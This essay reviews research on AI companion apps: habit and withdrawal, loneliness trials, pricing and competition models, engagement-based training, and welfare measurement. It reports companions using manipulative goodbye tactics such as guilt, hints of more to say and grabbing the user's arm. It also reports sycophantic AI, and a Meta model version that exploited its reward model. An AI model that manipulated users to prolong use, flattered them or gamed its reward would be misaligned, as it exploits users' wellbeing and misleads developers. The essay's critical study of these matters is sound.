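Several researchers interpret users' distress over changes to an app as a symptom of withdrawal. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* treats the grief and anger that followed Replika's removal of erotic role-play as resembling withdrawal. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues counted as withdrawal 22 posts by teenagers upset about updates, compared with five from people who couldn't stop thinking about the app after quitting. But some of those teenagers may just have been annoyed that a product they liked had got worse.

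Griffiths defines withdrawal as the unpleasant feelings people have when they can't continue an activity. This definition is too broad to show whether someone is addicted to an AI companion, because a widow who misses her husband would also meet it. Grief shows that a person valued what she lost, and people value good things as well as addictive ones.

The earlier table of Petra's evenings illustrates the same point. If her companion vanished in December, the Petra with a harmful habit would drop from 9 to 3, a loss of 6. The Petra with a beneficial habit would drop from 18 to 11, a loss of 7, so she might well grieve more. But she would still be slightly above the 10 she had on an evening alone in January, while the Petra with the harmful habit would be far below it.

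Whether a substitute helps may be a better clue. A smoker who can't get one brand will buy another, but someone grieving a friend doesn't want a quick replacement. Users who lose an AI companion react in both ways. Some move to another app at once. Others export their old conversations and try to rebuild the same character elsewhere, and one teenager who had tried similar apps still minded leaving the one that mattered most. A few avoid chatbots altogether after a loss, which is hard to explain as craving. Rebuilding a character looks like loyalty to a particular companion, though it could also be a habit that only that companion's history can satisfy.

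People can also grieve for something that was bad for them. One teenager whose favourite characters had been deleted called the dependence very unhealthy but said losing them still hurt. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues found that some users regained control of their time after a disruption and turned back to other people, while others remained distressed. These groups can't be told apart in the weeks after a shutdown, because nearly everyone who cared is unhappy then. If Petra lost her companion in December, it would be more useful to ask her in June how she was sleeping, whom she was seeing, and whether she would take it back.

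## Does continued use leave people better or worse off?

A conversation with a companion AI usually makes people feel less lonely for a while. Several weeks of conversations seem to have no effect on loneliness or to increase it slightly. People who use a companion heavily for a year tend to be a little worse off than other users, but the year-long studies are weaker evidence of causation because participants chose how much to talk. The main randomized trials last about a month at most.

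Together, these studies are the closest we have to an estimate of φ, the lasting effect of past use on well-being. Most measure loneliness, which is only one part of well-being.

### Relief after a single talk

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot for about fifteen minutes and then asked how lonely they felt. Chatting with it eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People also underestimated how much it would help them.

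One of the experiments lasted a week, and 922 people completed it. A research summary published by an app maker, *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), reports that on four of the seven days, people were significantly less lonely after talking to the chatbot than people in the control condition. Feeling heard explained more of the relief than the chatbot's performance did. Moen also cites an older meta-analysis of 14 studies, in which programs designed to build a relationship with the user reduced loneliness by about half a standard deviation. Most of those studies were tiny and at high risk of bias.

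People can feel less lonely after each talk with a companion AI and still grow lonelier over time. Suppose Petra scores 50 out of 100 for loneliness before her evening talk in January and 42 after it. In December she scores 58 before and 50 after. A study that only compared her scores before and after each talk would show an 8-point improvement both times, even though she goes to bed lonelier in December. De Freitas and colleagues had a control group, so they could have detected loneliness worsening within a week, but not over months. They say the long-term effect remains an open question.

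### Two to four weeks of assigned use

*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) studied 296 first-term university students. Every day for two weeks, the students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The chatbot did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026).

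A fellow first-year is a demanding comparison for the chatbot, since that student might become a real friend. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot is a poor replacement for a new acquaintance, but it provides no evidence that the chatbot did harm.

Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to use Replika or play word games and found no overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships after three weeks. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike, however, reported larger effects on their interactions with family and friends. The overall result is weak evidence of no effect, because a trial this small would detect a true difference of a tenth of a standard deviation only about one time in ten, or somewhat more often if researchers adjusted for participants' initial loneliness.

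*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither assignment made a significant difference to loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes.

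That last finding may only mean that lonelier people talked to the chatbot more, since the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, but news reports often cite it as evidence that heavy use harms people. Because everyone in the trial had a chatbot, the null result only suggests that the different versions had similar effects. Kirk and colleagues' finding that a warm AI left people no healthier than a cold one has the same limit.

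In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts the sample at 12,365. The people assigned to talk to AI rated the conversations as pleasant, but they became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood, and they ate more dinners alone.

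This is the strongest evidence that personal conversations with AI can do harm, but the harm may be slight. The *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) calculates that even 8,000 completed surveys would be enough to detect an effect of 0.06 of a standard deviation, so a clear result in a trial this size could still be small. The researchers never saw the conversations, and participants kept their own count of the days they talked. Someone asked by a survey company to discuss personal matters with ChatGPT every day may also get less out of it than Petra, who chose and personalized her companion.

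### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues instead took AI away from people who used it mostly for tasks rather than company. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of the 625 participants, a fifth had never used AI socially, and relationships or personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversation topics the researchers collected. The trial therefore tests what happens when people stop using an assistant for tasks such as finding recipes and writing emails.

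| Outcome | Two weeks without AI compared with one day (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- |
| Loneliness during the trial | −0.10 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14, not statistically significant |
| Time spent working | −0.05, not statistically significant |

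An effect of 0.10 is small. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who had gone two weeks without AI would be less lonely about 53% of the time. The estimate is also imprecise, with an uncertainty range of about 0.01 to 0.19. Mood and general well-being did not detectably change.

About 42% of participants in the two-week group said their social lives had improved, another 42% noticed little or no change, and 9% said they had worsened or gave a mixed account. Some had asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. While 19% described seeking out more interaction, only 8% explicitly mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have sought from AI.

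Participants knew which group they were in, and those who expected a break from AI to do them good may have reported that it did, which would make the measured effect too large. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group had dropped out by the final survey, although the estimate barely changed when the researchers adjusted for this. Nearly a fifth of those who finished the two weeks had used AI at some point when they weren't supposed to, which would make the measured effect too small.

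Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, 442 people answered a follow-up survey. Those from the two-week group were still less lonely, although the shared ChatGPT logs showed no clear difference in current use. In Allcott and colleagues' model, two people with the same use today but different recent pasts differ in well-being only through the habit stock, so a lasting fall in loneliness hints at a negative φ. Friendships that people had revived during the fortnight could explain the fall. But the two-week group also reported using AI less than the others, so current use may have differed between the groups.

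### A year of ordinary use

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over twelve months. It tested whether chatbot use predicted later loneliness and whether loneliness predicted later use, and the results depended on the measure. On a single question about emotional isolation, a rise in social chatbot use predicted a rise in loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

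A broad, stable measure may be slow to register a decline, and a single question may reflect only a bad week. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. Repeated surveys show which change came first, but a separate event, such as a divorce, can lead someone to turn to a chatbot in March and also make them lonelier in June.

In August 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues published *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, 244 of whom shared their chats (Stanford University, 2026). People with smaller social networks were more likely to use the chatbots for companionship. Users who sought companionship had lower well-being, particularly if they used the chatbots intensively, confided in them a lot and had little support from other people.

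*Social Junk Food* (SmarterArticles, 2026), an essay on the study, gives the coefficient for companionship as −0.48 and reports no link between light use for entertainment, productivity or curiosity and lower well-being. It also describes how the amount of companionship varied with the measure used. Only 12% of users named companionship as their main reason for using the app, but about half described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "companion", and more than 80% of the shared sessions centred on emotional or social support. A study that relied on stated reasons would misclassify many of these users.

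Zhang and colleagues surveyed their participants only once, so they can't say whether low well-being came before or after chatbot use began. In *Living with AI Companions*, much the same team followed up with Character.AI users after about a year. People who had used it intensively at the start were now using it more for companionship and telling it more about themselves, even after controlling for how much they had done both at the start. A habit model would predict this, but it would also happen if some people have a lasting need for company.

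Intensive use at the start had no direct link with well-being a year later. People who were still heavily engaged did have lower well-being, and they spent less time with others in person. The paper concludes that reduced contact mainly explains the link between use and well-being, but in its own figures reduced contact accounts for perhaps a quarter of that link. For someone one standard deviation above average in intensity of use, the path through reduced contact lowers well-being by about 0.02 of a standard deviation. The part of the link that contact doesn't explain is about 0.06, though this figure is not statistically significant.

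The researchers also measured contact only in the second survey. Some people may have used the app more because they had nobody to see that month. Intensive users were also less likely to return for the second survey, while people with low well-being were more likely to, so those who returned were not typical.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used social media posts for a quasi-experiment, which imitates a trial by comparing similar people without assigning them at random. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes the effects as highly dependent on context.

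### Three explanations for the link

Heavy users of companion AI tend to be lonelier than light users, and there are three main explanations. Lonely people may use companions more (selection), use may replace time with other people (displacement), or use may change what people want from company (preference shift). More than one can be true of the same person.

| | Selection | Displacement | Preference shift |
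| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What should happen if researchers assign people to use AI more | Loneliness stays the same | People see less of others and get lonelier | People enjoy others' company less, even if they see as much of them |
| What should happen when people stop | Loneliness stays the same | Contact recovers as they fill the gap | Company goes on feeling inadequate for a while |
| Main evidence so far | Folk and Dunn, Zhang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues, Fréget and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues |

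Selection is almost certainly part of the answer. Less connected people turned to chatbots more in the twelve-month study, and people with small social networks were more likely to seek companionship from Character.AI. Adjusting survey results for age or relationship status can't remove this problem, because people also differ in ways that no questionnaire covers. Random assignment removes it, since chance decides who uses AI. The French trial and the ChatGPT trial both used random assignment and found effects, so selection can't be the whole explanation for the kinds of use they studied. It could still explain most of the difference between heavy and light users of Character.AI.

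The evidence that AI use displaces time with other people comes from the same two trials. French participants who talked to AI ate alone more often, and ChatGPT users who stopped using it saw more people. In the ChatGPT trial, the difference in daily social contact grew over the two weeks, as we would expect if people need time to find company again.

AI may displace occasions for contact with other people as well as time spent with them. In her first week, Petra asked the assistant how to word a message to her sister. Without it, she might have asked the colleague beside her at the front desk, and the two might then have had lunch together. The assistant saved her a few minutes and gave her a good message, and there would be no sign of a problem in her usage record.

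Before their trial, Fréget and colleagues also suggested that talking about personal problems every day might make people ruminate on them. This could make somebody lonelier without taking time from friends. The extra dinners alone suggest displacement but don't rule out rumination, because people brooding over a quarrel may not feel like going out. Fréget made a similar suggestion to Osmonbekov.

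The best evidence of a preference shift comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. For three weeks, they had American adults discuss personal matters every other day with an AI that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them. The study had 1,364 participants, including a fourth group that had no AI.

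Compared with the neutral AI, the affirming AI narrowed the gap between how inclined people were to take a problem to friends and family and how inclined they were to take it to the AI by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. It also lowered their satisfaction with their real social lives from 5.70 to 5.51 out of seven. Both effects are about a fifth of a standard deviation. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so a loss of time with others doesn't explain these effects.

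The researchers attribute the fall in satisfaction to people starting to judge their friends by a higher standard. Participants who used the neutral AI felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 of a point. With the affirming AI, this gap was only 0.13, and the narrowing statistically accounted for about two-fifths of the fall in satisfaction. In Becker and Murphy's terms, the alternative to the companion had become less attractive, as it does in a harmful habit.

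The result could also reflect learning. People who discover that an AI is good at listening may take more problems to it without any change in what they want. In a separate experiment, a single conversation with an affirming AI led people to expect they would need more effort to feel understood by a friend, partner or relative, which looks more like a changed belief than a changed taste. The fall in satisfaction with real company is harder to explain by learning alone, but it was an exploratory measure, and the researchers didn't test whether it lasted after people stopped using the AI.

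To separate displacement from a preference shift, a trial has to assign use at random, measure both how often people see others and how much they enjoy it, and keep measuring both after the use ends. The ChatGPT trial came closest, but its participants had mostly used AI for tasks, and the rise in their satisfaction with social contact just missed statistical significance. Among established companion users, the two effects may also reinforce each other. If Petra goes out less because she has the companion, she may get out of practice and then find a noisy dinner with friends more tiring than she used to.

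### How far do the results conflict?

Many of the findings seem to conflict because the studies compare different things. The same chatbot can be better than YouTube, equal to a journal and worse than a new friend. It can also comfort someone tonight and leave them lonelier next month. The differing findings on time spent with other people are also compatible. The French trial compared daily AI conversations with ordinary life, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared two kinds of AI, which may have reduced time with other people by the same amount.

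The evidence on general well-being is mixed. Life satisfaction fell in the French trial, but two weeks without AI did not detectably improve well-being among the ChatGPT users. The French trial was about twenty times larger, and its participants were asked to have personal conversations. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. Linthicum and six co-authors treat the net effect of companions as an open empirical question in their report on the Stanford workshop.

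### Who seems to benefit?

People with little human support may gain the least from companion AI. Among Character.AI users, the link between using chatbots for companionship and low well-being was stronger for this group. Moen describes a study that surveyed 1,200 Chinese college students three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt supported by chatbots were less lonely at the next survey, but they were also more anxious about social interaction, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. The benefit was significant only among students who had strong support from other people.

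Older adults may be an exception. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 of them talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. But people often join such programmes when they are loneliest, so some would have felt better after a few months anyway.

Even if isolated users have the lowest well-being, they might be worse off without the companion. Much depends on what they would do instead. Li and colleagues gave one group of students a person to text, which most lonely people don't have late at night. If Petra mainly uses her companion on evenings when she would otherwise watch television alone, she may lose very little, and De Freitas and colleagues' results suggest that she gains some comfort. But the same ninety minutes could leave her worse off if she would otherwise have rung her sister.

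## Why would a company deepen the habit, and how?

Petra pays the same subscription whether her evenings with the companion leave her better or worse off. The company's income depends on how much she would mind losing it, which grows with her habit stock.

### What a habit is worth to the seller

In the worked example with temptation, access to the companion is worth 13.5 pence a day to Petra in her first month, when she has no stock, or about £4 a month. Once she has settled at ninety minutes a day, access is worth 67.5 pence a day, or about £20 a month. She would never sign up if the company charged £15 a month from the start, but she would pay that price and stay if it first gave her four free months.

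A harmful habit is worth just as much to the company. If φ is −0.5, Petra would still pay up to £20, because her past use harms her whether or not she renews, and her projection bias makes her ignore the harm another month will add.

Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre, argues that attachment also protects AI companies from competitors. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there. Chatbots have weaker network effects, so companies rely more on a user's bond with their particular system to keep her. That bond can fade, though. Companion apps have long sessions but lose many of their users in the long run, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, so most people who try one evidently don't get stuck.

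### Three ways to charge

In the worked example, temptation adds half an hour a day to Petra's use. If the app sold advertising, that would give the company 50% more of it to sell. Advertisers also pay for information about the people they reach, which gives the company a reason to design a companion that gets users to confide in it. In January 2026 OpenAI announced advertising on the free version of ChatGPT, and it has promised to label the adverts and keep them separate from the chatbot's answers. Goutbeek doubts that such promises last, because Facebook weakened its early promises about user control as its commercial incentives grew.

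Under a flat subscription, an extra half hour of conversation adds costs but no revenue, so the ideal subscriber is strongly attached but talks very little. The company can't simply cut her minutes, because use builds the habit stock, but it has a reason to look for cheaper ways to build it. For example, a message saying that the companion missed her costs almost nothing to send. A subscription therefore removes the incentive to prolong conversations, but the company still has an incentive to make her evenings without the companion feel worse.

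If the company charges for each message, its revenue again rises with use, but Petra now sees a price every time she continues. A price of 10 pence an hour would cut her settled use from 90 minutes a day to 80. Prepaid bundles weaken this restraint because she has already paid for the messages she sends at eleven at night.

### Competing for the same evening

Competition can fail to protect users from an exploitative app, even when they can choose another. Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, show when this happens. In their model, each platform chooses how addictive to make its service. A more addictive service is worth less to the user overall, but once she has joined, an extra minute on it is worth more to her. She sees how addictive each service is, decides which to join, and then divides a limited amount of time among them. The platforms are free and earn money in proportion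 to the time she spends on them.

In one of the illustrative formulas, a user who spends *a* hours on a service with addictiveness *d* gets a benefit of 1 − e^−(*a* − *d*), and gives up a benefit of 0.5 from other activities for each hour she spends. Suppose Petra has 0.6 hours a day to spare.

| Market | Addictiveness | Petra's net utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One companion | 0 | 0.15 |
| Two companions, both choosing freely | 0.07 | 0.11 |
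| Two companions, both held at zero | 0 | 0.22 |

A company with no competitors has no reason to make its companion addictive, because it already gets all of a user's spare time. When there are two companies, each can take time from the other by making its companion slightly more addictive, and both keep doing so until the user would be just as happy using only one. This leaves the user worse off than under a monopoly, despite having more choice.

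The result reverses when she has plenty of time. A monopolist then makes its service more addictive to fill more of her day, up to the point where she is barely willing to join, while competing companies hold back because they could lose her to a rival. Companions probably fall between these two cases. Petra's evening is short, but the companion can also take time from her sleep, so her available time isn't completely fixed.

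The model covers only features that make a service both worse and harder to put down. Better memory might instead make both the whole relationship and the next minute of use more valuable, and Ichihashi and Kim find that competition over such features improves quality.

They also find that platforms choose zero addictiveness if they charge a fixed price and earn nothing from attention. Users may still prefer the free, addictive services, because a fixed price can leave them worse off than the addictiveness does. The model assumes that the user pays once, before any habit forms, and knows how addictive the service will be. Petra instead decides every month whether to pay, and her habit stock raises the most she will pay from £4 to £20. A subscription company can profit from that rise, so the result applies much better to her first payment than to her tenth.

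### Users who misjudge what they are getting

Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, compare advertising with subscription when some users are naive about adverts. In their model, a platform mixes entertainment with targeted adverts for a product that suits some people and not others. Each advert gives the viewer a hint about whether the product suits her, but the hint is sometimes falsely encouraging, and naive users underestimate how often this happens.

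Suppose the product suits half of all users, and the hint is encouraging for 80% of those it suits and 40% of those it doesn't. A sophisticated user raises her estimate to 67% after an encouraging hint and lowers it to 25% after a discouraging one. The average estimate across all such users stays at 50%, so adverts help them choose but don't increase total sales. A naive user who thinks an encouraging hint is never wrong raises her estimate to 100% after an encouraging hint and lowers it to 17% after a discouraging one. The average across naive users rises to 67%, so the seller will pay to advertise to them.

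A platform that must choose between heavy advertising and charging a fee chooses heavy advertising, unless naive users are nearly as well informed as sophisticated ones. Sophisticated users then stay away, and both groups end up worse off than if the platform didn't exist. Naive users buy too much of the advertised product, which raises its price for everyone. A platform that can offer both plans tends to put naive users on the one full of adverts and charge sophisticated users a fee. Competition between platforms only partly helps, because naive users overvalue the adverts.

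In the model, everyone who joins the platform spends the same fixed time on it, and users' naivety is about products rather than their own future use. The model therefore can't show that advertising deepens a habit, but it suggests that a company's choice of how to charge depends partly on which mistakes its customers make. A companion could make the mistake about adverts more likely. If Petra has been telling her companion how badly she sleeps, an advert for a sleep supplement may seem like advice from somebody who knows her.

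*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when some users are naive about the service itself. A leading platform and a weaker rival each choose how much harmful but engaging content to show. Rational users consider the harm when deciding which platform to join, while naive users ignore it. The leading platform can show only harmful content and earn as much as possible from naive users, or it can show less and keep the rational users too.

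Suppose the most harmful design earns £3 a month per user but drives every rational user away. A monopolist could reduce the harm just enough to keep them and earn £2.40 from every user. It will do so only if more than 20% of users are rational, because below that share it earns more from the naive users alone at £3 each. If a rival enters, the leader must reduce the harm further to keep rational users, which lowers its earnings to, say, £2 per user. Keeping them is then always worthwhile only if more than a third of users are rational. Between 20% and a third, the leader in the model sometimes gives up on rational users and switches to the most harmful design, so competition makes users worse off. Above a third, competition makes users better off, provided the leader's advantage over its rival is large.

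When few users are rational, weakening the leader doesn't help anyone. Naive users don't switch, and the rival serves the rational ones but makes its service harmful enough to cancel out everything they gain from it.

Real companion users may be closer to the naive type. The social media users in Allcott and colleagues' experiment predicted their habits well but hardly acted on those predictions. Banchio and colleagues also assume that the leader has the same advantage with every user from the start, but a companion's advantage comes from its history with one person and grows as they talk. Petra might become fully rational in December and still stay, because by then no rival would have that history with her.

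### How engagement enters training

A company that wants more engagement can use software to find which replies increase it, without writing clinging messages itself. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this approach at Chai Research, which runs a companion app. The researchers trained a *reward model*, a second, smaller model that scores possible replies. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

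The scores came from users' behaviour. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it. Another version counted a reply as good if the user didn't press the button for a different one. The researchers compared these versions and a chatbot without a reward model in a thirty-day trial, giving each to a separate group of new users.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
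| --- | --- | --- |
| The user answers | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The second version barely lengthened conversations but brought back twice as many extra users as the first, so long conversations and return visits evidently depend on different things. This is mildly reassuring about subscriptions, because it suggests that people return to a chatbot when its replies satisfy them. In other tests, with more data, the researchers lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

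Companies can also train on ratings. On Chai, 84% of rated replies got the top score of four stars, and a reward model that predicted four-star replies had no detectable effect on conversation length. So the replies users rate highly can differ from the ones that keep them chatting. Ratings can also miss effects that come later, since Petra gives hers at eleven at night and feels the tiredness in the morning. Goutbeek adds that models trained on people's ratings learn to flatter and agree.

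Meta has published a much fuller account in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes fifteen versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed from January 2024. The team defines its goal as improving engagement, measured by breadth and depth. *Breadth* is the average share of days on which people use the characters, and *depth* is the amount of use among people who use them at all. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. The team also trained models to predict what users would do next, and used two of them to select training examples. One predicted a thumbs-up, and the other predicted whether the user would answer within ten minutes.

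The company tested each public version for a week on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. In the other version, depth fell by 2.9%. That version had learned to write replies that scored well on the reward model rather than replies that people liked. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations. The team now treats a rate above 65% as a warning.

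This is good evidence that a large company optimises companions for engagement and succeeds, but weak evidence that it deepens habits. People may talk more because the characters have improved, and the model did become much better at following the instructions that define a character. A one-week test is also too short to reveal a habit that builds over months.

Both companies' methods score one reply at a time, so they don't directly reward the chatbot for influencing a user over weeks. Training on longer-term results could reward that, and might teach a system to change what its users want.

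Even so, scoring single replies can penalize a companion for letting a conversation end. Suppose Petra types that she is off to bed. If the companion wishes her goodnight and she puts her phone down, Chai's simplest scoring marks that reply as a failure, as it does the last reply of every conversation. If the companion adds that it has something to tell her and she asks what, the reply counts as a success. Meta's ten-minute signal also favors the second reply. A model can learn to prolong conversations this way even if nobody intended it.

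### What companions say at goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and two co-authors studied how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with a companion, and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times on each app and sorted the companions' answers by hand.

In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the answers were manipulative by the researchers' definition. The share was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas said the number was much larger than the team had expected. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support well-being, gave no manipulative answers.

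The simulated users were newcomers, so the audit doesn't show what companions say to someone like Petra after a year. Many users would also never see these messages. In records of real conversations with Flourish and two chatbots outside the audit, only 12% to 23% included a goodbye, though goodbyes were more common in long conversations.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave a randomly chosen reply, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

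| Chatbot's answer to the farewell | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to leave the app (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A plain goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| It demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| It exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

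Every tactic kept people longer, and enjoyment didn't explain why. Hinting that the chatbot had more to say worked by making people curious. Anger led people to write more with all the tactics, often to tell the chatbot off. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving, and many stayed just long enough to be polite. In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't need an established bond.

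The direct effect is small. The most effective tactic added 82 seconds, which is 1.5% of Petra's ninety minutes. The experiments show that a chatbot can keep people in a conversation after they have said they want to leave, without giving them anything they enjoy. But they didn't measure whether people came back the next day, so they can't show that such messages build a habit.

### Do cancellations and reputation restrain companies?

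A company that annoys its customers should lose them. The last column of the table supports this for the crudest tactics, guilt and mock restraint, which raised the intention to leave by more than 20 points.

A small loss of customers would make such tactics unprofitable. Suppose an app funded by advertising loses 5% of its users each month, so the average user stays 20 months. A hook at every goodbye adds 1.5% to the time each user spends in the app. If it also raised the monthly loss to 5.1%, the average stay would fall to 19.6 months, and the company would lose about 2% of its revenue per user, more than it gained.

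But the company could easily miss the extra departures. One a month per thousand users is about one a week per 4,000. In a one-week test, chance could hide a difference that small even with a million users in each group, while the extra minutes would be obvious. A company that chooses designs by weekly tests can therefore adopt a feature that loses it money.

Fear of cancellations also won't stop companies from using the most effective tactic, which is to hint that the companion has something more to say. This kept people in the conversation longest, and they were no more inclined to leave the app than people who got a plain goodbye. De Freitas told Karpas (2026, *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*) that users might turn away from an app if they noticed the manipulation, but that they are bad at noticing this kind. If companies drop whatever provokes complaints and keep whatever holds attention,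 they will end up with the tactics that users don't notice.

The ratings came from people with no attachment to the imaginary app, who could picture leaving it without losing anything. Attached users may complain about something else. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025, users who had bonded with it protested, and the company restored it within days. Replika reversed its removal of erotic role-play after a similar outcry. Goutbeek treats both cases as signs of lock-in. They show that public pressure can change companies' decisions, but here it led them to restore what users were attached to.

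### Intended or found by accident?

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* does not establish how the farewell messages arise. Developers may have written instructions that produce them, or training for engagement may have produced them without anyone intending it. They may also come from the characters, which users can write themselves on several of these apps. A character written as a melodramatic jealous lover will grab the user's arm to stop them leaving, whatever the company wants. Researchers trained Chai's early chatbot on novels because they found that ordinary dialogue made it dull.

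No simple explanation fits the differences between apps. Chai's researchers had published a method that rewards chatbot replies when users answer them, yet Chai had the lowest share of manipulative farewells among the five commercial apps. Its system may have changed by the time of the audit. Flourish had no manipulative farewells, which shows that a companion app can let people leave without them. But Flourish differs from the other apps in its purpose, characters and source of income, so we can't tell which of these explains its result.

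The company could use its own records to find out whether the clinging replies come from written instructions or from training. If they come from instructions, they should disappear when engineers remove those instructions. If they come from training, they should be rarer in versions of the model saved before the engagement stage. Meta's team already makes a similar check for style, looking after each stage of training for habits such as overusing emojis or a stock phrase. The same check would work for replies to "goodnight".

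## How can welfare be measured when use changes what people want?

A company could find out exactly why its companion AI tries to keep users from leaving and still not know whether those users are worse off. It could ask them, but their answers are hard to interpret if talking to the companion has changed what they want.

Suppose that in January Petra would rather spend a free Friday evening with friends, but by December she would rather spend it with her companion AI. She keeps to her plans and regrets nothing. In both months, a researcher asks her to rate the two kinds of evening out of ten.

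| | Friday with friends | Friday with the companion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her rating in January | 9 | 3 |
| Her rating in December | 5 | 8 |

By her January ratings, every Friday with the companion loses her six points. By her December ratings, it gains her three.

### January's tastes or December's?

The argument for using the January tastes is that the company did not shape them. A company that can change its customers and then ask them whether they are satisfied can pass almost any test.

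But in January Petra had never had a companion that knew her well. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as having a child, teach people things they couldn't have learned otherwise and change what they care about. Nobody can reliably judge such an experience in advance. Petra's 3 was still a guess, even though a year of evening conversations may change a person less than having a child does.

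In December Petra has tried both kinds of evening, which is an advantage, but people also adjust their wants to what they can get. Jon Elster called such wants *adaptive preferences* in *Sour Grapes* (1983), whose title refers to the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. If Petra's friends stopped inviting her after she had turned them down all spring, her 5 for an evening with them might reflect the lack of invitations more than anything she has learned about them.

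Elster's account suggests checking whether a preference lasts when the lost option returns. One that comes from experience should last, while an adaptive one will often reverse. If Petra's friends start inviting her again and she still prefers the companion after a couple of months of going out, we have more reason to trust her December rating. If she changes her mind, the cause could be the invitations or her habit stock, which shrinks while she is out.

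Another weakness of later approval is that people may approve of whichever life they ended up with, a problem Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discuss in *As Judged by Themselves* (2019). If Petra had joined a choir in January instead, she might be just as glad of that by December, so her approval of the companion wouldn't show that it was the better choice.

Hindsight can also be one-sided. In *My Future Self and I*, an article in the Cato Institute's magazine, Thomas Firey (2002) wishes he had put his student beer money into index funds. He would be richer, but he doubts that a youth spent reading the investment pages would have been better for him.

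### The self who makes the plans

Gruber and Köszegi defend judging smokers by their long-run preferences, which leave out the extra impatience of the moment. They point out that smokers would use these preferences if they voted today on a tax that started tomorrow. They also consider respecting the impatience of today's smoker and correcting only for that of her later selves. This would lower the best tax somewhat, but not by much unless people are extremely impatient.

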